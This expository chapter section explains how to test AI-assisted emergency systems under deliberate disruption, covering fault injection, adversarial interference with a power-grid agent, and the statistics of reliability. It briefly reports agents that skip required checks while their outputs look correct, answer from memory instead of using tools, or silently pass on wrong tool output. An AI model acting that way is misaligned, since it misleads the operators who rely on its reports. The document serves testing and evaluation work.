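Engineers have built parts of the theory into software. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, measured an aircraft's capacity for manoeuvre by how far its actuators, the devices that move its control surfaces, were from their limits. For a control input u with a maximum of u_max, the remaining share is:

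c = 1 − |u| / u_max

Conventional autopilots tend to disengage when they can no longer cope, which may be the worst moment for the pilot to take over. In one tested alternative, the pilot monitors the autopilot's remaining capacity and gives it two estimates about the fault before that capacity runs out. The system can also relax its performance goals to keep some capacity in reserve. In simulator tests with an airline pilot and several students, arrangements based on remaining capacity followed the intended flight more closely and kept more capacity in reserve.

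This works because an actuator has a known limit. Some of a call centre's limits are also known, such as its phone lines, computing power and dispatchers' time. Software can track how much of each is left, forecast when it will run out and warn people early. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) scores graceful extensibility in robots and similar agents as the highest level of stress at which they still perform acceptably. These scores are easy to compare, but they capture less than Woods's idea because testers have to choose the kind of stress in advance.

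Software is less able to detect that its whole model of the situation is wrong. In the slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) warns of literal-minded machines, which act correctly for the world in their model even though the real world has changed. The slides also summarise a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, in which flight crews played a central part in resolving trouble with automation by reconfiguring the automated systems. Some configuration changes were hidden from the crews, and it wasn't always clear which system or person controlled what.

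Designers can therefore make improvisation easier even if they can't automate it. The invented assistant should show which mode, rules and instructions are active, let a supervisor switch off one part without losing the others, and accept calls from a source nobody planned for, such as a new text-message line. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) makes the related point that in a completely new kind of failure, operators have to work out what to do and then change the system while it's running.

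AI agents that write and test code could do more of this work than most of Woods's cases suggest. An agent might build the text-message line in minutes. But somebody still has to decide whether the line is worth the risk, ask the neighbouring county for dispatchers, and accept that some callers will wait longer so that others can go first. Those decisions require authority over people and money, and the county has to assign that authority before the flood. It also has to pay for staff who have time to spare on ordinary days, and budget reviewers may see them as waste.

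## Testing the system under deliberate disruption

The invented county now has a ranked list of disruptions, written requirements, a detector, five modes and a recovery plan. To find out whether these work together, testers have to cause the disruptions on purpose and measure what happens. They should start with cheap, harmless tests and move to expensive or risky ones only after the system passes them, because a fault found early is easier to fix and hurts nobody.

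### Replay, simulation, exercises and live trials

Testers can start by replaying a past crisis. They run recorded calls from a flood, perhaps one in a neighbouring county, through the assistant and compare its rankings with what crews later found. The recordings include the shouting and bad lines of real calls, but the callers can't react to the assistant's rankings. During a live flood, someone ranked too low might ring again and lengthen the queue. The recordings also leave out everyone who never got through. A replay is an even weaker test if engineers have already used the same event to improve the system, as Google did with the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye.

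The next stage is simulation with fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors, losses or delays and watching what the system does. Testers can cut the link to the model's host at the peak of a surge, repeat this a hundred times, and combine it with a frozen location feed even if the two have never failed together. But a simulation contains only what its builders put in. The delivery robot described earlier needed to look only one step ahead to stay within its limit in 4,000 idealised runs, but the physical robot repeatedly broke that limit with the same setting.

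Exercises also test the staff. Actors phone in reports of a scripted flood, dispatchers handle the calls on a copy of the system, and testers cause faults without warning. The county can then measure how long it takes somebody to notice a fault, and check whether that person has the authority to change modes. However, the dispatchers know that nobody will die, and they probably expect trouble. An exercise at the end of a night shift would be more realistic than one on a Tuesday morning, but the county can afford only a few exercises at either time.

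Limited live trials, such as the half-hour drills suggested earlier, come last. On a quiet day, a supervisor cuts the link while real calls come in, with somebody ready to restore it. This can expose faults that exist only in the working system, such as an expired password on the backup computer. It can't show how the centre would cope with flood-level demand, and the supervisor shouldn't cut the link during a flood to test that.

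Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, suggest a similar gate for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using outside tools. An organisation could require an agent to reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving it from an isolated pilot to real work.

### How fault injection works

A fault injector is a program that sits between two parts of a system and alters what passes between them. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built one for agents in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. It intercepts each request to a tool and either lets it through or causes a fault by blocking the request, delaying it or changing the answer. It then logs what it did. The table lists its six kinds of fault, each with an invented equivalent for the call centre.

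| Fault | What the injector does | Equivalent in the location feed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Replaces random characters | A street name has a wrong letter |
| Incorrect output | Substitutes words | The feed names another street |
| Invalid output | Changes the type of data | Text arrives where the software expects a number |
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | "Location service unavailable" |
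| Delayed response | Waits before answering | The position arrives 30 seconds late |
| Silent drop | Never answers | The position never arrives |

Faults also differ in duration. A permanent fault affects every later request, a transient one affects a single request, and an intermittent one comes and goes. Retrying overcomes a transient fault but wastes time on a permanent one, so a system that handles one well may handle the other badly.

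Testers should run every case both with and without the fault, leaving the fault injector in place both times so that the injector itself can't explain a difference in results. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses fixed random seeds, which make runs repeatable and let researchers compare designs under matched faults. In that test, each step has a set probability of a fault. At 10% a step, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault, so longer tasks get a harder test. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records real tools' responses and replays them with a fault added, so that a developer can test a repair against the same failure.

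Testers also need to confirm that the fault happened. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, 55 of the 450 runs that should have had faults had none, in some cases because the agent never used a tool. Leaving these runs out increased the measured fall in the agents' scores from 60% to 67%. The county could similarly underestimate the effect of losing the link if its test cut the link after the last recorded call had gone through.

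### A power grid with false readings

In one example of a full test, Tjhay and colleagues studied an AI agent that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how the grid's parts connect. They ran it in Grid2Op, a simulator, on a standard simplified network with 14 connection points, or buses. They averaged the results over 35 episodes, each lasting up to four simulated weeks (8,064 five-minute steps). The disturbances changed only the readings the agent received, not the grid itself, so any additional damage came from the agent's decisions.

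The researchers used three kinds of disturbance:

- **Random faults** imitated missing or wrong measurements and lasted half an hour on average. The chance of a new fault at each step ranged from 20% to 100%.
- **Gradient-based changes** shifted the readings slightly at every step, in the direction that made the agent's best action look least attractive.
- **Learned interference** came from a second AI program, which had trained to choose the moments and changes that would do the most harm.

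The researchers measured robustness by comparing each disturbed run with an undisturbed one. Under random and gradient-based disturbances, the grid survived for more than 90% of its usual time in most cases, and the agent earned more than 90% of its usual reward, its score for running the grid well. Under the learned interference, both figures dropped below 30%. Tests using only random faults would have made this agent look robust.

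To measure resilience, Tjhay and colleagues tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed rewards over time. They measured each fall from the start of the decline to its lowest point, and each recovery from there to the highest reward that followed. In one gradient-based episode, the reward fell for about 190 steps, or 16 hours, and recovered over about 110 steps, or nine hours. The area between the two curves gives the total loss, much like the lost-performance formula for the call centre.

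They also measured how closely the disturbed grid resembled the undisturbed one. If a and b are lists of numbers that describe the two grids at the same moment, then:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Identical grids score 1. The table shows the main results, with random faults at their lowest and highest rates.

| Measure | Random, 20% | Random, 100% | Gradient-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
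| Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Falls in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Steps to the lowest reward | 479 | 431 | 476 | 424 |
| Steps from there to recovery | 527 | 405 | 467 | 518 |
| Area between reward curves per 1,000 steps | 47 | 78 | 10 | 109 |
| Falls in similarity per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| Steps for similarity to recover | 331 | 304 | 452 | 1,057 |

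### Recovery scores need survival figures

The learned interference did by far the most damage but produced the fewest falls in reward. Tjhay and colleagues don't explain this. The most likely reason is that a blackout ends the run. An agent whose reward keeps falling and recovering for four weeks will have many falls, while one that blacks out the grid after its first fall will have at most one. It may have none, since they don't state how they count a fall with no recovery.

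The numbers fit this explanation. With survival below 30%, the average run under learned interference lasted fewer than about 2,400 steps. At 0.38 falls per 1,000 steps, such a run would contain about one fall at most, compared with about five in a nearly full-length run with random faults at 20%. An average fall and recovery under learned interference took 942 steps, so many runs probably ended before a second recovery could finish.

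The area probably has a similar gap, because it seems to cover only the steps before a blackout. Random faults at a rate of 40% produced an area of 146, compared with 109 for learned interference, even though under random faults the agent kept most of its reward and the grid stayed up for much longer. The similarity measure is more accurate. On that measure, learned interference no longer causes the fewest falls, and recovery from it takes 1,057 steps, or 3.7 days, more than twice as long as from any other disturbance.

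An average recovery time can mislead a buyer if it leaves out the times a system never recovered. In an invented example, two assistants each go through 20 simulated floods. The first recovers every time, always within six hours and after three hours on average. The second recovers within an hour in five floods and stays down in the other 15. Averaging only the recoveries makes the second assistant look at least three times as fast. The share of floods in which service was back within six hours is 100% for the first and 25% for the second.

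A tester should therefore report survival first, count a run that ends in failure as having no recovery, and keep adding up that run's lost performance until the planned end of the test. The tester should also fix the level of performance that counts as recovery, as the county's requirement does. In the power-grid study, recovery instead ends at the best reward reached after the low point, even if that is still below normal.

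Tjhay and colleagues studied one agent on one small simulated grid. They left agreeing pass marks with grid operators to future work, so their results can't show whether the agent is fit for use.

### Language-model agents with failing tools

Iannillo and colleagues gave 25 tasks to agents built on two open models, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. They used three popular software frameworks and repeated everything three times, for a total of 1,350 runs, including those without faults. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of software problems and changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

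Faults cut the average score for task completion from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. But agents still finished between 88% and 97% of the disturbed runs, depending on the model and framework, so a monitor that counted finished tasks would have detected little of this drop. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, though the margin of error was wide. Some agents ignored the tools and answered from memory. One did unit conversions this way and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Answering from memory may do no harm in unit conversions, but an emergency assistant that guessed a caller's location could send a rescue boat to the wrong street.

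Rabanser and colleagues got better results. They tested 15 commercial models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with a 20% chance of a fault, and most stayed close to their normal accuracy. The choice of faults probably explains part of the difference. In Iannillo and colleagues' mix, 91% of faults were permanent, so an agent usually couldn't succeed by trying again. They call this mix a stress test because people are more likely to report faults that persist. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Neither result gives a general figure for how well agents tolerate faults, so a buyer needs to test with the faults its own suppliers are likely to have.

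If a crisis plan tells an agent how to recover, those instructions need testing too. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected temporary refusals, server errors and lost permissions while agents filed incident reports in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. When an agent tried to stop early, it received either a list of unfinished steps with advice or a neutral reminder that it could take another turn. With GPT-4o mini, an older model, advice lowered the success rate from 65.7% to 57.4%.

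In all 20 cases where the neutral version succeeded and the advised one failed, GitLab had sent a request to wait for one or five seconds, and the advised agent gave up instead. This may be because its advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, but Gupta couldn't isolate the cause.

Newer models handle disruption better. In a later experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude completed every recoverable case with a known outcome. But in an earlier experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with advice than without it. With advice, it failed 17 cases that it completed without advice, all during bursts of server errors, and it completed no additional cases.

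Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios each. The best passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Most of the failures were silent, with agents using wrong tool output as if it were correct instead of crashing. The county's tests should therefore include faults that leave the screen looking normal, since a test that only disconnects components would miss them.

### Changed inputs and faulty partners

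In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, many models handled broken tools better than reworded instructions. The tests presented each task in five paraphrases, and some models' accuracy dropped noticeably when the wording changed. People calling about a flood word the same request in many different ways, so this weakness matters more to the call centre than a rare server error.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) separated changes to the request from damage to the tool's answer, in 15,456 cases across seven models. The models did well, to varying degrees, on undisturbed cases and substantially worse on disturbed ones. Damaged answers caused the most trouble. Combining two kinds of disturbance gave results that the separate tests didn't predict. For the simulated drones and robot hands described earlier, success against one disturbance was likewise a poor guide to success against another.

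Some systems divide a task among several agents, so faults in the messages between them can also cause failures. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted these messages 15,882 times, and 80.2% of the affected tasks failed. Among the failures with complete records, about a fifth gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. That share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the remaining text still looked like a proper message.

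The arrangement of the agents mattered far more than the model. In two arrangements, evidence had only one route to the agent that made the final decision, and about 3% of tasks succeeded despite the faults. In another, a second route carried the same evidence directly to that agent, and 53.0% succeeded. Changing to that arrangement rescued 19–27% of failed tasks, while changing the model rescued less than 5%. However, the injector put no faults in the second route, which made the test easier for that arrangement. The protection failed where a fault reached every route, just as two data lines would both fail if they ran through the telephone exchange by the river and it flooded.

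*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) seems to contradict this. It made some agents error-prone, and the hierarchical team lost the least performance, 5.5% compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the hierarchical team was one of the two that almost always failed. The two studies define their teams differently, but the type of fault probably matters more, because agents can correct a mistake they see but not a message that never arrives. A supplier's claim that a team of agents is "fault-tolerant" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the type of fault.

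### One success and many

Most published scores come from a single try at each task, but in a crisis the system has to succeed repeatedly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference with 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% of answers right on a single try. A model counted as reliable on a group only if it answered all four variants correctly four times each. On this measure the same five averaged 85.8%.

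Small gaps between models on single tries became large when the models had to succeed repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that made at least one model fail, so error rates on everyday questions are probably lower. They also caused no disruptions, and disruptions would probably raise error rates.

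The same arithmetic applies to a task with many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. With 99% success per step and 50 steps:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Four tasks in ten would go wrong somewhere. To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to get 99.9% of steps right.

Real errors are often not independent. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time on single tries and got 92.4% of questions right on all 16 tries. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 70%. It did better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time and get the rest right every time. Failures on different variants in a group, however, were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon was fully reliable on 80.5% of groups, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures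 were independent between variants. The formula is therefore useful as a warning, but finding the actual rate requires testing the whole task.

It also leaves out recovery. If a check catches and repairs half of the errors before they do harm, the effective success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and success over 50 steps rises to 78%. The county's response to a lost link has only five steps: detect the loss, start the rules, tell the dispatchers, test the repair and return to full service. If each step worked 99% of the time, all five would work about 95% of the time.

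### How many trials are enough

Suppose the county wants to show that the switch to the reduced mode fails less than 5% of the time. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The county needs enough trials to make a lucky streak unlikely, which by convention means a chance of 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 5%, the smallest n that works is 59, because a switch that failed one time in 20 would pass all 59 trials only 4.8% of the time.

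| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials: 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the rule to tests of job applicants who may use AI, and notes that five clean runs show only that the rate is below 45%. Even if the power-grid agent had survived all 35 of its episodes, that would have shown only that its failure rate is below about 8%. If one trial fails, the county needs 93 trials in total to support the same 5% claim.

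Many agent tests are much smaller. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) ran two trials per configuration and used five tasks in each of four subject areas. Researchers can pool such trials to compare designs, but two successes on one task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% on that task.

The four stages can't replace one another. Testing 59 link failures of 15 minutes each takes less than 15 hours in a simulator, but would take almost 15 years at four live drills a year. The county therefore has to get its failure rates from simulation and use drills to check whether the simulation left something out.

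The trials must also be independent. If testers replay one recorded flood 59 times, they have tested only one flood, and all 59 runs may succeed because that flood happened to be easy. Repeats are still useful because a language model can give different answers to the same call. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Testers can find inconsistent answers by repeating a scenario, but they need new scenarios to find weaknesses that the old ones didn't test.

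Finally, the result covers only the disruptions in the sample. Passing 59 link-failure trials is no evidence that the system can handle a frozen location feed. Testing each of the seven disruptions in the county's table to the same standard would take 413 trials, and testing all 45 pairs of its ten dependencies would take 2,655. A simulator could run that many, but no number of trials can put an upper limit on how often the system will fail in a disruption that nobody has thought of.

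### Judging the evidence

Someone at the county has to decide from the supplier's test report whether to accept the system. A sensible start is to match each requirement with the test meant to support it. The requirement names a disruption, a minimum level of performance and a recovery time, so the test must cause that disruption and measure both performance and recovery time. High scores on ordinary calls or a public benchmark don't show that the system meets the requirement. The most useful finding is often that some requirements have no matching test.

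A test should also check every part of the requirement. Gupta scored the final result separately from the steps that agents had to take along the way. Of 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 ended with the right files and reports but failed the full requirements, nearly all because the agent had skipped required reading or checks. At the call centre, dispatchers might flag the required share of urgent calls during an outage, but the system would still fail the requirement if the notice about the lost link never appeared.

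The reviewer then needs to know who had seen the scenarios before the test. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on those. The county could ask its dispatchers to write flood scenarios that the supplier wouldn't see until the day of the test.

Missing runs are suspicious because a system that crashes during a test often leaves no result. Gupta planned 1,944 runs in the main experiment and accounted for all of them. Interruptions or unclear records left 65 outcomes unknown, so Gupta recalculated the results using the best and worst possible outcomes for those runs. For GPT-4.1, the known outcomes suggested that advice raised the success rate by about one percentage point. With the unknown outcomes included, the effect could have ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 11.1, so Gupta called the comparison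 inconclusive. Gupta also disclosed choosing which experiment to present as the main one after seeing the results.

Selective reporting can make the 59-trial rule unreliable. Suppose a system fails 5% of the time and the supplier may start a new series after any failed trial. The supplier then has a 39% chance of completing a series of 59 clean trials within ten attempts. The reviewer should ask for a list of planned trials, dated before the first one, and for the outcome of each.

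The marking can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues started with 50 customer-service tasks but kept only 26, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Gupta wrote a second checking program, and it agreed with the first on all 1,879 known outcomes. But both programs read the same records, so both could have missed an error in the recording. The county would get a more independent check if an experienced dispatcher re-marked a random sample of calls.

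Test results apply only to the version tested. If engineers repair a fault after the fortieth trial, the count goes back to zero, because the repair may have broken something else. Later changes to the model, the thresholds, the fixed rules or the host's software also call for new tests. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time even when the agent hasn't changed, because the databases and tools around it will have. The county can match the effort to the change. After rewording an instruction, it could rerun the stored calls and the link failures overnight. After replacing the model, it should repeat all four stages, starting with the replays and including an exercise with the dispatchers who will rely on the new model.
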